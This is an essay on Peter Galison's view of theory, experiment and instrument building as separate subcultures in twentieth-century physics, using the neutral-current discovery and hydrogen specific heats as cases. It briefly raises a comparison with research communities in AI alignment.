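# Theory, experiment and instrument building as separate subcultures in twentieth-century physics, and the comparison with AI alignment

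## The claim and the two accounts of science it opposed

Twentieth-century physics had three broad kinds of specialist. Theorists worked out what the laws of nature might be, experimenters tested and measured, and instrument builders designed and made the apparatus. Peter Galison, an American historian of science, has argued since the 1980s that these were separate subcultures, meaning groups within one science whose practices, values and standards are stable enough for an outsider to recognise each group over time. They differed in what they accepted as proof, in their careers and in when their work changed direction, but physics remained one field and no group absorbed the others.

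Galison argues in *Trading Zone* that science is strong and stable because it is disunified. On his account, when one part of physics goes through an upheaval, people in the other parts can usually carry on, so physicists keep something familiar to work with.

The groups are easiest to tell apart by their members' daily work. A theorist changes a sign in an equation and finds that the theory now violates parity (mirror symmetry), or adds a term with more particles and finds that it now needs an infinite number of parameters. An experimenter sorts data. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1990), reviewing Galison's first book, picks out a scene from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where physicists stand around a table stamping IN or OUT on candidate events, the recorded collisions that may show what they are looking for. They have no rigid routine for deciding these cases, and newcomers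 learn the skill by apprenticeship. Instrument builders can spend whole careers on components. Members of the International Nuclear Target Development Society, which Galison mentions, make beryllium plates for other physicists' experiments.

Galison developed the claim in opposition to two earlier accounts of what holds science together. Philosophers and historians of science had based one on observation and the other on theory.

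### Observation as the foundation

The logical positivists were philosophers and scientists, many of them in Vienna, who in the 1920s and 1930s wanted to give all of science a single foundation. Rudolf Carnap's *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928) was the most ambitious attempt. Carnap tried to construct physics, then psychology, then the social sciences, from elementary pieces of one person's experience. The construction was to start from protocol sentences, bare reports of what someone perceives at a given moment. One of Carnap's examples describes a pointer at 5, a spark and an explosion, and then a smell of ozone. For the positivists, a claim had meaning if and only if scientists could translate it into reports like these.

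On this view observations accumulate, and theories are a convenient way of organising them. Many eighteenth-century chemists, for example, believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red mercury compound and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. Priestley thought the gas was air with its phlogiston removed, which could therefore absorb more phlogiston from the flame. Antoine Lavoisier thought it was an element, oxygen, which combines with whatever is burning. For a positivist, both men had the same laboratory facts, and chemists kept those facts when they gave up phlogiston for Lavoisier's theory because it organised them better.

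Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, draws this account as a diagram of historical periods, with time running from left to right. Observation is an unbroken strip along the bottom. Above it is a row of blocks, one for each theory, with a break wherever scientists replaced one theory with another. He calls the picture a "central metaphor" because it determines in advance where historians will look for continuity and where they will look for rupture.

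The drawing fits the young Carnap better than it fits Otto Neurath, another leading member of the Vienna group. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, denies that science can start from reports that are certain. He imagines a scholar named Kalon who writes with both hands at once. With his left hand Kalon writes that he saw nothing in the room except a table, and with his right that he saw nothing except a bird. These protocol sentences contradict each other, so at least one must be rejected. Neurath compares scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never put into dry dock. A diagram of his view would therefore show some revisions in the bottom strip. This weakens Galison's argument only modestly, since Neurath still relied on a single language, shared by every discipline, to hold science together.

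### Theory as the foundation

In the 1950s and 1960s a number of philosophers and historians attacked the idea that observation could be a neutral base. They mainly argued that observation is theory-laden, meaning that what counts as an observation depends on theory. The term goes back to the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who in 1958 called seeing a theory-laden undertaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) illustrates the point with a thermometer. A reading is evidence about a patient's temperature only if certain claims about how thermometers respond to bodies are true, whether or not the person holding the thermometer has ever thought about them.

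Put that way, the thesis is mild, and most philosophers of science now accept something like it. Paul Feyerabend made a much stronger claim. He held that observation statements are entirely theoretical, and that scientists who adopt a new theory may restructure any part of the phenomena. Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), wrote that scientists on either side of a revolution work in different worlds, so that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley had seen dephlogisticated air.

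Kuhn and Feyerabend both called such rival theories incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. In science, it means that rival frameworks lack a common language into which both can be fully translated. For example, "dephlogisticated air" has no exact equivalent in Lavoisier's chemistry, which contains no phlogiston for air to lose. A translator can write "oxygen" to refer to the same gas, but this loses what Priestley meant to imply about why things burn. The word "planet" raises a similar problem. Ptolemy's astronomy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus reversed this. In 1962, Kuhn meant more than a failure of translation. Carrier (2002), in *Incommensurability and empirical comparability*, counts four elements in Kuhn's early version: the two sides use different concepts, tackle different problems,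 judge solutions by different standards and perceive things differently.

Kuhn's position is easy to exaggerate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, he insisted for decades that incommensurable theories can still be compared, and he gradually narrowed incommensurability to failures of translation among small clusters of related terms.

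Galison draws this second account by turning the positivist diagram upside down. Theory is at the bottom and observation on top, and every break in theory extends up through observation, so nothing continues across the break. The diagram is fair to Feyerabend's more sweeping statements and to Kuhn's early work, but less fair to Kuhn's later work.

In *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), the philosopher John Norton also gives reasons to doubt that the breaks were ever so deep. He argues that Hanson conflated two senses of "seeing", one physiological and one psychological, and that Kuhn relied too heavily on the likeness between a change of theory and a picture that flips from duck to rabbit. He considers Feyerabend's argument the most rigorous of the three, but historically wrong. Einstein could name the experiments that favoured special relativity over Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, which assumed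 an ether filling space, and he could describe them in words that did not prejudge the choice.

The choice of foundation affects what historians write. Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off. Carl Hempel, a philosopher on the positivist side, described an orderly progression from fact to theory in which Anders Ångström mapped the spectral lines, Balmer found the formula and Niels Bohr finally explained it. Imre Lakatos, who believed that theory drove science, thought physics would hardly have been delayed without Balmer, because theorists would have deduced the same result. Galison compares the two versions to show how much Hempel and Lakatos had in common, since each treated one layer of science as primary and made the other follow it. Kuhn's book was even published in the positivists' own *International Encyclopedia of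 Unified Science*, which Galison considers more fitting than people usually realise.

### How Galison's alternative took shape

Galison spent a year in a plasma physics lab before he wrote history. His first book, *How Experiments End* (1987), examines how experimenters decide that they have seen something real and can stop. Pickering (1988) lists its three central cases: measurements between 1915 and 1925 of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation; the discovery around 1937 of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron; and the discovery at CERN in 1973 of weak neutral currents, a previously unseen form of the weak nuclear force.

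Galison (2010) recalls in *Trading with the Enemy* that this work led him away from Kuhn. He did not see experimenters treating their practices as incommensurable before and after a theoretical break, such as the arrival of special relativity in 1905. Experimenters also accepted effects on different grounds from theorists. But he was equally unhappy with colleagues who reacted by placing all of reality in experiment and dismissing theory.

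Hacking was the best-known defender of experiment at the time. His remark in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experimentation has a life of its own became a catch phrase, according to *The Shape of Experiment*. He meant that experimenters do a great deal besides testing theories, and that much of what they learn survives when theories change. Many philosophers credit the book with starting the philosophy of experiment. In *Were experiments ever neglected?*, Simons and Vagelli set out to check that account. Hacking (1997) also argues, in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, that physicists regularly manipulate things they could never observe, using them as tools to produce new phenomena, and that this is the strongest evidence that such things are real.

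Galison took over the phrase and agreed that experiment was independent, but he disagreed with Hacking about theory. As Galison reads him, Hacking was a realist about the things experimenters can handle and an antirealist about high-level theories, so he rejected objects supported only by theory, including black holes. Galison thought this underrated the constraints on theorists. They cannot simply posit whatever would suit the data, because conservation laws, symmetries and other commitments rule out nearly every change they try. Black holes appear in the equations even when assumptions about matter vary enormously. Galison argues that theorists are entitled to trust a result that persists when they change their assumptions, just as experimenters trust an effect that persists when they change the sample or the temperature.

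I think the later history of black holes favours Galison here, though not decisively.

In 2015 the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves from two merging black holes, so the theorists were right to be confident. But black holes don't meet Hacking's test, because nobody has manipulated one.

The 1988 essay also diagrams Galison's own view. The diagram has three layers, for theory, experiment and instruments, which break at different times, an arrangement he calls intercalation. No layer is permanently at the bottom. Each has what he calls partial autonomy, meaning that a group can set its own problems, standards and pace while still depending on the other two. *Philosophy in the Laboratory* (1988), Galison's short reply to Hacking, gives two examples from the physics of the day. Experimenters had just discovered high-temperature superconductors, which accepted theory had made seem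 unlikely. String theorists, meanwhile, had spent a decade on work many orders of magnitude away from anything a laboratory could observe.

Galison then ran into a problem. Kuhn had identified a scientific community by what its members shared: a view of what exists, accepted ways of finding out about it, an understanding of the basic laws, and their own conferences, journals and preprints. By those criteria, experimenters and theorists looked like two communities. Kuhn had to explain how scientists before a revolution could communicate with scientists after it. Galison now also had to explain how theorists and experimenters could communicate on any given day. He admits that his picture had made incommensurability "much worse". He had wanted an account in which the layers of physics gave it strength, but in the account he had, the layers were separating.

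His 1988 essay is more optimistic than this. In it he compares the three layers to staggered brickwork, which is stronger than bricks stacked in line, and concedes only that the image explains too little about how the layers interact. Still, the difficulty was real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn himself came to think that incommensurability can arise between neighbouring specialties of the same period, as well as between successive theories.

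Galison found a way out in 1989, in linguistics. He had been reading about the simplified languages that develop where peoples meet, including Tom Dutton's history of Police Motu, a contact language that expanded until its speakers could use it for radio programmes and everyday life. It struck him that two groups can trade without agreeing on what the traded goods mean, and that theorists and experimenters might do the same with predictions and results. He developed the idea in *Image and Logic* (1997), a long history of particle detectors and the people who built them. *What can particle physicists count on?* (Galison, 1999) describes the book as both a continuation and a critique of *How Experiments End*, since it shifts attention from experiments to the instruments that many experiments share.

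The finished claim is that the groups were separate enough to keep their own standards but had enough dealings with one another to remain one field. Physicists did not always manage this, so we also need to ask what conditions allowed theorists, experimenters and instrument builders to coexist, and what happened when those conditions failed. The same question arises for AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers or users intend. Some alignment researchers produce definitions and proofs, some run experiments on trained models, and some build tools for measuring what goes on inside those models. Do they have the conditions that kept physics together?

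## Separate careers and separate standards of proof

For much of its history physics had no separate groups of theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, because one person could do all three jobs. Galileo made telescopes, rolled balls down inclined planes and worked out the mathematics of falling bodies. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, helped to found thermodynamics in the mid-nineteenth century and also designed a galvanometer that could detect the faint signals coming through the Atlantic telegraph cable. Galison treats the three-way division as contingent and specific to particular periods, and notes that instrument makers and experimenters have at times been the same people.

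### How the careers separated

By the late twentieth century, most physicists had to choose a specialty early. Many universities admitted graduate students as either theorists or experimenters, and a growing number of students earned doctorates for work on instruments alone. This choice largely determined what physicists read and whom they met. Instrument builders had journals such as *Nuclear Instruments and Methods*. Theorists had journals such as *Theoretical and Mathematical Physics*, a winter school at Karpacz in Poland, and their own institutes in Santa Barbara, Trieste and Leningrad. Physicists often sent preprints, drafts circulated before publication, only to colleagues of their own kind. Galison, who compiled these examples, finds similar divisions outside particle physics. Theorists of solids and liquids often met without experimenters, and astronomers held separate meetings on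 radio and optical techniques.

Few people crossed over later, and colleagues discouraged it. Enrico Fermi was the great exception. In 1934 he published a theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, and in the same year he was in Rome bombarding one element after another with neutrons. Galison thinks physicists made a hero of Fermi because only a handful of people had managed both theory and experiment in fifty years. A document from Fermilab, the American accelerator laboratory near Chicago, states with some regret that an ordinary mortal could no longer work both in the laboratory and in the study, as Faraday and Rayleigh had.

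The claim of three subcultures also fits the second half of the twentieth century much better than the first, at least in the United States. In continental Europe theorists and experimenters already had separate institutes early in the century, and they often dealt with one another by post. American universities began to hire theorists in the 1930s and put them in the same buildings as everyone else. J. Robert Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley was the only strong theory group there before the Second World War. Other departments might have one notable theorist, such as John Slater or John Van Vleck, among many experimenters, which was hardly enough to form a subculture. The historian Jeff Hughes, reviewing Galison's *Image and Logic*, points out that in Britain Ernest Rutherford and other experimenters had their own ways of doing theory, and accepted specialists in quantum mechanics only around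 1928 to 1932.

### What convinces each group

Separate journals and conferences mattered mainly because the groups judged evidence differently. Each had its own standard of demonstration, Galison's term for what a group required before it accepted that an effect, entity or result was real.

Theorists can't change a theory at will. One of the simplest constraints to state is unitarity, which requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to one. A theorist who leaves out a particle may violate it. Renormalisability is a less obvious requirement. In quantum theories of forces, calculations beyond the first approximation tend to give infinite answers. If a theory is renormalisable, theorists can absorb the infinities into a few quantities that experimenters measure, such as the electron's mass and charge, and then predict everything else. If it isn't, each finer approximation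 needs new parameters, so the theory predicts less and less.

These requirements can push theorists into believing in things they did not want. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity, but it had extra solutions with negative energy. Dirac first tried to interpret them as protons, the only positive particles then known. Other theorists showed that the particle had to have the same mass as the electron, and in 1931 Dirac accepted that it must be one nobody had seen. Carl Anderson photographed it, the positron, the following year. Experimenters did not produce an antiproton until 1955, long after most theorists had come to expect one. Galison attributes the theorists' confidence to how few assumptions the conclusion requires. Anyone who accepts special relativity, and that causes act only on their immediate surroundings,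 has to accept that every particle has an antiparticle, whatever the forces turn out to be. Theorists came to accept black holes for a similar reason.

Some constraints deserve less trust. Galison's list includes naturalness, the expectation that the ratios between a theory's free parameters should be close to one. Because of naturalness, many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider at CERN to find new particles, but it has not found them.

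Experimenters want an effect to persist when they change the conditions, and they also try to probe it more directly, for example with a higher-energy beam or a stronger amplifier. An experimenter may treat a prediction that a theorist regards as nearly unavoidable as one more hypothesis to test on the next run of data. In *Material Culture, Theoretical Culture and Delocalization*, Galison suggests that theorists and experimenters may mean quite different things when they talk about an electron.

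Galison says less about what satisfies instrument builders, but the history of detectors gives a fair idea. In the 1920s physicists counted nuclear fragments by watching for faint flashes on a screen. A dispute between laboratories in Cambridge and Vienna destroyed confidence in the method. Physicists turned to electrical counters, but according to Hughes these were often just as unreliable at first. Before any particular discovery, they needed a device that worked repeatedly and failed in ways they understood.

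Galison worked mainly from documents and interviews and had a thesis to defend, so it helps that the anthropologist Sharon Traweek found similar differences by watching physicists at work. *Science Musings* (1992) recounts Traweek's fieldwork in the 1970s and 1980s at the high-energy laboratories Fermilab, the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California and KEK in Japan. In *Beamtimes and Lifetimes* (1988), Traweek reports that theorists were more likely than experimenters to think of a detector as something that simply records nature, while people who ran detectors knew how much adjustment and interpretation went into a result. Money and local custom also affected standards of reliability. One group kept a detector that its members could regularly tinker with to rule out other explanations of what they saw. The builders at KEK aimed for stability, partly because their funders expected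 the machine to last for years.

Traweek also found that the groups had much in common. Theorists and experimenters belonged to a community that considered itself perhaps "the intellectual elite", according to a passage quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article *'Beamtimes' a Look at Little World of Studying Big Ideas*. That sense of belonging to one field may have made their disagreements easier to live with. But her evidence comes only from particle physics, where theorists and experimenters depend on the same few accelerators.

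### Neutral currents at CERN and Fermilab

The discovery of weak neutral currents in 1973 and 1974 shows these standards in use. The weak force causes beta decay. In the interactions physicists already knew, a neutrino, which has no electric charge and passes through most matter, hits a nucleus and turns into a muon. The collision also throws out a shower of hadrons, particles such as protons and neutrons. Physicists call this a charged current because electric charge passes between the particles. In a neutral current, the neutrino bounces off and remains a neutrino. Since neutrinos leave no track, the detector records no muon, only a shower of hadrons that seems to start from nothing.

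Hardly anyone expected to see neutral currents. Experimenters had looked for them in the decay of kaons, particles with a property called strangeness, and had found almost none. For example, kaons decayed into a pair of muons less than a hundred-millionth as often as they underwent the comparable charged-current decay (Europhysics News, 1974). These decays all changed strangeness. Physicists knew much less about neutral currents that did not change strangeness, but almost nobody saw a reason to treat the two cases differently.

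Steven Weinberg in 1967 and Abdus Salam in 1968 proposed a theory combining the weak force with electromagnetism, in which neutral currents should be common. Galison shows in *How the First Neutral-Current Experiments Ended* (1983) that for about four years the theory had no effect on what experimenters planned to do. Then in 1971 Gerard 't Hooft proved that it was renormalisable. This met a standard of the theorists' own, and they started calculating the theory's consequences and pressing experimenters to test them, although no laboratory had produced any new evidence for it.

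The experimenters had built their detectors mainly to look for the W, a particle that was supposed to carry the weak force. The detector for Experiment 1A (E1A) at Fermilab originally recorded an event only when a muon came out, so it could not have found a neutral current. Weinberg telephoned Carlo Rubbia, one of the experiment's leaders, to urge a search, and Larry Sulak, a young physicist at Harvard, built new electronics that responded to hadrons alone.

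Theorists at CERN wanted the physicists working on Gargamelle, a bubble chamber, to look for neutrinos bouncing off electrons. The calculation was clean because the strong force wasn't involved. Paul Musset, one of the experimenters, preferred to look for collisions that produced hadrons, which were messy to calculate but, according to the CERN Courier, more than a hundred times as likely.

Neutrons made the hadronic events hard to interpret. Neutrinos also struck the magnets and floor around Gargamelle and knocked neutrons out of them. Like a neutrino, a neutron leaves no track in a bubble chamber, and when it hits a nucleus it can produce a shower of hadrons without a muon, just as a neutral current would. The group therefore had to work out how many of its candidate events were caused by neutrons.

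Some photographs helped, because they showed the whole process. A neutrino interaction with a muon released a neutron, and the neutron made a second shower further along. The group called these "associated events". André Rousset used them to estimate the neutrons whose origin nobody could see. Suppose that a neutron created inside the chamber has an average probability *p* of producing a visible shower there. If *AS* is the number of associated events and *B* the number of showers from neutrons of unseen origin, then, assuming that neutrons are in balance with the neutrino beam that produces them,

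*B* = *AS* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If *p* were one half, for example, there would be one hidden neutron shower for every associated event. The group could estimate *p* from how far neutrons travel in the liquid. Even in more realistic versions of the calculation, neutrons accounted for no more than a fifth of the excess.

Two members of the collaboration, Jack Fry and Dieter Haidt, were not satisfied with the simpler arguments. The group had noted that its candidates were spread evenly along the chamber, whereas neutrons from outside should have thinned out. But according to the CERN Courier, neutrinos also struck the coils along the sides, so neutrons could enter evenly along the whole length. Fast neutrons could also produce more neutrons in a cascade and reach deeper than the simple estimate allowed. Answering these objections took a detailed computer simulation.

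By March 1973, counting only showers above a minimum energy, the group had 130 candidates against 551 ordinary events with neutrinos, and 83 against 191 with antineutrinos. It also had a photograph of a single electron, apparently knocked forward by an unseen neutrino. A scanner at Aachen had picked out the track in January but misclassified it, and a research student, Franz Hasert, recognised it as an electron. Very few other processes could produce such a picture.

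Galison found that different arguments convinced different physicists. The electron excited those who were used to bubble chambers, where one good photograph had sometimes been enough for a discovery. Several others found Rousset's calculation especially convincing. Some trusted the computer simulations, and some held out until they had dealt with cascades and stray kaons. One member remembered André Lagarrigue, a leader of the collaboration, coming into his office nearly every day with a new possible source of error. The published paper shows little of this and reduces Rousset's argument to one sentence. Rivalry also influenced the timing of the announcement. Rubbia let it be known in July that Fermilab was close behind, and Musset announced the discovery on 19 July.

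E1A, which had a large tank for measuring hadrons followed by a muon detector, had a different weakness. A muon that left the tank at a wide angle could miss the detector, and an ordinary event would then look like a neutral current. Sulak and several undergraduates simulated how often this happened and still found too many events without muons. David Cline and Alfred Mann, the other two leaders, were uneasy about relying on a simulation, so they rebuilt the apparatus to catch muons at wider angles. When they replaced four feet of iron with a steel plate thirteen inches thick, the signal disappeared.

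| When | Experiment | Events without a muon per event with one | What the group concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1973 | Gargamelle | 0.24 (neutrinos), 0.43 (antineutrinos) | Promising, but neutrons still to subtract |
| August 1973 | E1A, original detector | 0.42 ± 0.08 | Neutral currents exist |
| September 1973 | E1A, original detector, more data | 0.29 ± 0.09 | Neutral currents exist |
| November 1973 | E1A, rebuilt detector | 0.05 ± 0.05 | No sign of them |
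| Winter 1973–74 | E1A, rebuilt detector, corrected | up to 0.12–0.15 | Neutral currents exist |

The beams differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the swings are obvious. In November Cline, Mann and Rubbia drafted a paper reporting no neutral currents and signed a letter to tell Lagarrigue. They never sent the letter, but Rubbia took an unsigned copy to Europe. CERN's director general, Willibald Jentschke, called in the Gargamelle physicists and cross-examined them. They stood by their result, which they were also checking. That November and December, the group fired protons into the chamber to see whether cascades behaved as its simulation assumed (Haidt 2018).

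The mistake came from the thinner steel, which let hadrons through. The physicists counted these hadrons as muons and so misclassified real neutral-current events. The group had put this leakage at 13 per cent, less than half the true figure. On 13 December Cline, who had spent years setting lower and lower limits on neutral currents, wrote to the others about a signal of roughly 10 per cent: "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away." He still wanted clear individual events, and five of the twenty best candidates showed no hint of a muon. A few days later three colleagues finished a careful study of the leakage, and the signal grew. Other physicists joked that Fermilab had discovered "alternating neutral currents". E1A's results appeared in April and June 1974, and by then other groups were finding neutral currents too. According to Europhysics News (2010), the community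 took about a year to acknowledge the discovery.

### Pickering's reading and Galison's reply

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist with a doctorate in particle physics, drew a very different lesson. His *Constructing Quarks* (1984) argues that theory and experiment are in symbiosis. Theorists give experimenters problems worth working on, experimenters give theorists data they can use, and both have an interest in continuing the exchange. In his account, when physics changes, theory and experiment change together into a new "self-contained, self-referential package", and physicists have no neutral evidence for comparing it with the old one. His article on the neutral-current experiments, *Against Putting the Phenomena First* (1984), opposes the habit of explaining physicists' belief in neutral currents by the currents' existence, since that was what the physicists were trying to establish.

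Much of Galison's own evidence supports this. The Gargamelle group noticed energetic showers without muons in 1971 and thought they were curious neutrons. It took similar pictures much more seriously once theorists wanted neutral currents. Helmut Faissner, who led the Aachen group, later blamed the mistaken low limits of the 1960s partly on "mental blocking, by theoretical prejudice". Without Weinberg's telephone call, E1A might not have had electronics that could record the events.

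Galison replies that Pickering makes physics too malleable, and that physicists could not make theory and experiment agree just by wanting them to. He argues that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders each work under constraints that the others cannot remove, and that agreement between them is meaningful because it is hard to reach. His example in *How Experiments End* is Cline, who had reasons to deny that neutral currents existed, including his whole career and a drafted paper, but changed his mind because of the data.

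The events of autumn 1973 are awkward for Pickering's account. The E1A physicists knew what Weinberg's theory required and what CERN had announced, and they could easily have agreed with both, since they already had a paper that did. Instead they came close to publishing the opposite result. A study of how hadrons pass through steel, which did not assume Weinberg's theory, persuaded them otherwise.

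Pickering's side can fairly answer that physicists look harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Galison himself says the error lasted as long as it did partly because the physicists working on the rebuilt detector were finding what they expected. They might well have published in November and been believed for years if CERN had found nothing. So expectations influenced which errors people looked for and when they stopped looking, though they did not determine how many hadrons got through the plate.

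Pickering later raised a broader objection, that historians can tell real constraints from accidents only once they know how things turned out. In the symposium on Galison's book, the historian Harry Marks replies that some things do change more slowly than others, and that historians can check which. Here they can do so without hindsight, because people at the time could already see that a single mistake was unlikely to have produced both signals. Gargamelle's main problem was neutrons, while E1A's was misidentified muons.

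On balance, the case supports Galison on which conclusions physicists could defend and Pickering on what they chose to look for. It also complicates Galison's view that each group has one standard of proof, since experimenters in the same collaboration disagreed about whether a single photograph or a statistical excess was better evidence. None of this requires relativism, as the philosopher James Woodward (1989) argues in an essay whose examples include neutral currents. He accepts that theorists and experimenters have different skills and preoccupations, but argues that the grander conclusions sociologists have drawn about social construction do not follow.

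At a conference in Philadelphia in April 1974, Richard Feynman, a leading theorist, took up Mann's suggestion that experimenters should study neutral currents in their own right and not merely compare them with Weinberg and Salam's theory. Theorists had prompted the search for neutral currents, but they did not settle its result or decide what came next. This supports the view that the groups can coexist only if each can reject another's claims by its own standards, using checks that do not assume those claims are true.

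## Changes that came at different times in theory, experiment and instruments

Experimenters could test Weinberg and Salam's theory in 1973 because most of their laboratory work did not depend on it. They had learned to read bubble-chamber pictures before theorists took much interest in neutral currents. Galison thinks this is usual in physics. When theorists change their minds about something basic, experimenters normally have methods they can keep using, and theorists can carry on much as before when the instruments change. His 1988 diagram shows this staggered pattern, or intercalation.

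Galison describes the idea as inverting the quantifiers. For every break, there may be some strand that continues, even if it is a different one each time, just as a town can have a shop open at every hour of the night without any one shop staying open all night. The positivists wanted one strand that continued through every break. Many of their critics showed that there is none and concluded that nothing continues, which does not follow.

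None of Galison's three strands is permanently stable. Experiment has had upheavals too. For example, the early study of how rubbed objects attract and repel did not develop smoothly into later experiments on electricity. Galison expects breaks in different strands to come at different times, but he leaves historians to check this and allows that breaks sometimes coincide.

Galison also denies that any one of theory, experiment and instrument building leads the others. Readers can easily miss this because he writes so much about machines. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, the physicist Freeman Dyson contrasted Kuhn's revolutions, led by ideas, with "Galisonian" revolutions, led by tools. Galison (1999), in *Author's Response*, had already rejected that reading. He thinks replacing a history dated by theory with one dated by experiment would repeat the old mistake,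 because physics is "multiply periodised".

### Hydrogen and the quantum revolution

Galison's main example is the arrival of quantum mechanics. In 1926 and 1927 theorists were rebuilding their account of matter, while experimenters went on measuring spectra, the radiation from hot bodies, and specific heats (the heat needed to warm a substance by one degree). He says little about how this worked in practice, but Gearhart (2008) shows it by closely following one of these measurements in *David Dennison, the specific heat of hydrogen*.

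A hydrogen molecule is shaped roughly like a dumbbell and can store heat by rotating. In 1912 Arnold Eucken found that the specific heat of hydrogen gas falls sharply at low temperatures. Physicists attributed this to the quantum rule that a molecule can rotate only with certain energies. In a cold gas, collisions are too weak to start most molecules rotating, so rotation stops absorbing heat. In 1913 Einstein and Otto Stern came strikingly close to Eucken's figures, but the older quantum theory never explained the fall satisfactorily. Others who worked on the problem before 1927 included Bohr, Planck and Schrödinger.

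In the modern theory the permitted energies are

*E*ₙ = *B* *n*(*n* + 1), with *B* = *h*² / 8π²*J* and *n* = 0, 1, 2, …

Here *h* is Planck's constant and *J* is the molecule's moment of inertia, which measures how hard the molecule is to set rotating. The older quantum theory had *n*² in place of *n*(*n* + 1). In both theories, the gap between neighbouring energies grows by 2*B* at each step. Spectroscopists, who study the light that substances emit and absorb, could therefore work out *J* from the spacing of a molecule's spectral lines without deciding which theory was right.

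By 1926 they had values of *J* between about 1.25 and 1.85, in units of 10⁻⁴¹ g cm². Theorists who worked backwards from the specific heat got between 1.4 and 3. The rough agreement was spurious, because the spectral lines came from molecules in excited states, whereas the molecules in a cold gas are in the ground state, the state of lowest electronic energy. Lines involving the ground state lie in the far ultraviolet, which air absorbs, so the experimenters had to pump the air out of their apparatus. In 1926 Gerhard Dieke and John Hopfield were the first to see hydrogen absorb light there. Takeo Hori, a Japanese spectroscopist at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, then made further measurements and found *J* to be 4.67, more than double the accepted value. Owen Richardson in Britain reached about the same figure by an indirect method.

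David Dennison, an American theorist who was also in Copenhagen, used Hori's value in 1927. Werner Heisenberg had just shown that identical particles obey special rules in quantum mechanics. Dennison applied these rules to hydrogen's two protons and concluded that the gas is a mixture of two forms, one restricted to even values of *n* and the other to odd. The forms change into each other so slowly that a cooled sample keeps the proportions it had at room temperature, one part even to three parts odd. On that assumption the theory fitted the measurements, and Gearhart adds that it gave persuasive evidence that protons have spin. Experimenters kept measuring specific heats through the 1930s and extended the work to heavy hydrogen.

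So the measurements that theorists had never satisfactorily explained with the old theory became evidence for the new one. This is very hard to reconcile with the view that a revolution changes every part of experience. However, the case is more complicated than Galison's brief mention suggests. Gearhart calls the ultraviolet work a breakthrough, and it came in the same year as much of the new theory. Physicists kept the technique but not the accepted value of *J*.

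Changes in theory could also alter what physicists concluded from the same measurements. Theorists use a numerical constant to infer how unevenly charge is distributed in a molecule from the way a gas responds to an electric field. According to *Kuhn Losses Regained*, a study of the American theorist John Van Vleck, this constant rose by a factor of almost 14 between 1912 and 1926 as theorists tried successive versions of quantum theory, then returned to its original value with quantum mechanics. An experimenter who measured the same gas throughout could therefore have reported very different charge distributions.

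### Why the breaks are staggered

On Galison's account, the changes were staggered because individuals and research groups made choices for their own reasons, so nobody had to plan the pattern. An experimenter who wants to test a radical theory will prefer instruments that colleagues already trust, because a strange result from an untried instrument could come from a fault in the instrument. A builder with a new detector has a similar reason to try it first on particles whose behaviour is well known. If enough people behave like this, changes in theory, experiment or instruments will tend to come when the other two are stable.

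The dispute between Cambridge and Vienna in the 1920s, which discredited the counting of flashes on a screen, provides some support. In the symposium on Galison's *Image and Logic*, Jeff Hughes says that physicists looked for more reliable evidence while trying to undermine as little existing work as possible. Until the early 1930s they mostly used electrical counters alongside other instruments, not in competition with them.

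A comparison of dates gives a more mixed picture.

| Period | Theory | Experiment | Instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Special relativity | Measurements of fast electrons continue | No major change |
| 1911 | Rutherford's nuclear model of the atom | Counting of flashes on a screen continues | First cloud-chamber photographs of particle tracks |
| 1925–27 | Quantum mechanics | Spectroscopy and specific-heat work continue | Existing techniques, extended into the ultraviolet |
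| 1928–32 | British experimenters accept quantum specialists | Discovery of the neutron redirects nuclear research | Electronic counters; first accelerators |
| 1940s | A workable quantum theory of electrons and light | Precise microwave measurements; large teams | Electronics from wartime radar |
| 1950s–60s | Several competing approaches | Bubble-chamber groups of up to a hundred people | Bubble chambers |
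| 1971–74 | Theorists take up Weinberg and Salam's theory | Neutral currents | Existing detectors, modified |
| From the mid-1970s | The new theory becomes standard | Larger collaborations | Detectors that combine pictures with electronic counting |

The years 1905 and 1925–27 fit Galison's claim well. In 1911 theory and instruments both changed, although experimenters could go on counting flashes. In 1928–32 and again in the 1940s, theory, experiment and instruments all changed within a few years of one another.

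A sceptic could also object to how historians choose the dates. Hughes complains that Galison picks instruments we now know were important. The cloud chamber was one of many devices in Cambridge in 1919, and nobody could have known that it would matter more than the rest. Hughes also thinks Galison neglects the period from 1928 to 1932. This is one of the two periods in which the breaks bunch together, so leaving it out makes physics look more staggered than it was, though Hughes does not draw that conclusion himself.

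Ideally, historians who had never heard of intercalation would have dated the breaks in each strand. There are plenty of such histories for theory, but far fewer for experiment and instruments. Helge Kragh's *Quantum Generations* (1999), a standard history of twentieth-century physics, mentions experiment only occasionally, according to Physics World. The dates for experiment and instruments therefore come largely from Galison and his critics. These dates are better evidence that the breaks were staggered than of how regular the staggering was.

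### How often everything would change at once

A simple calculation shows why staggering might matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each strand breaks on average once in 20 years and that a break in one has no effect on the others. The chance that at least one strand breaks in a given year is

1 − (19/20)³ ≈ 0.143,

which means a break somewhere about every seven years. The chance that all three break in the same year is

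(1/20)³ = 1/8,000.

Physicists in this imaginary world would live through frequent upheavals but would almost never lose everything familiar at once. Real upheavals take time, though, and if we count in five-year periods instead of single years, the same assumptions imply that all three strands would break together about once in 430 years.

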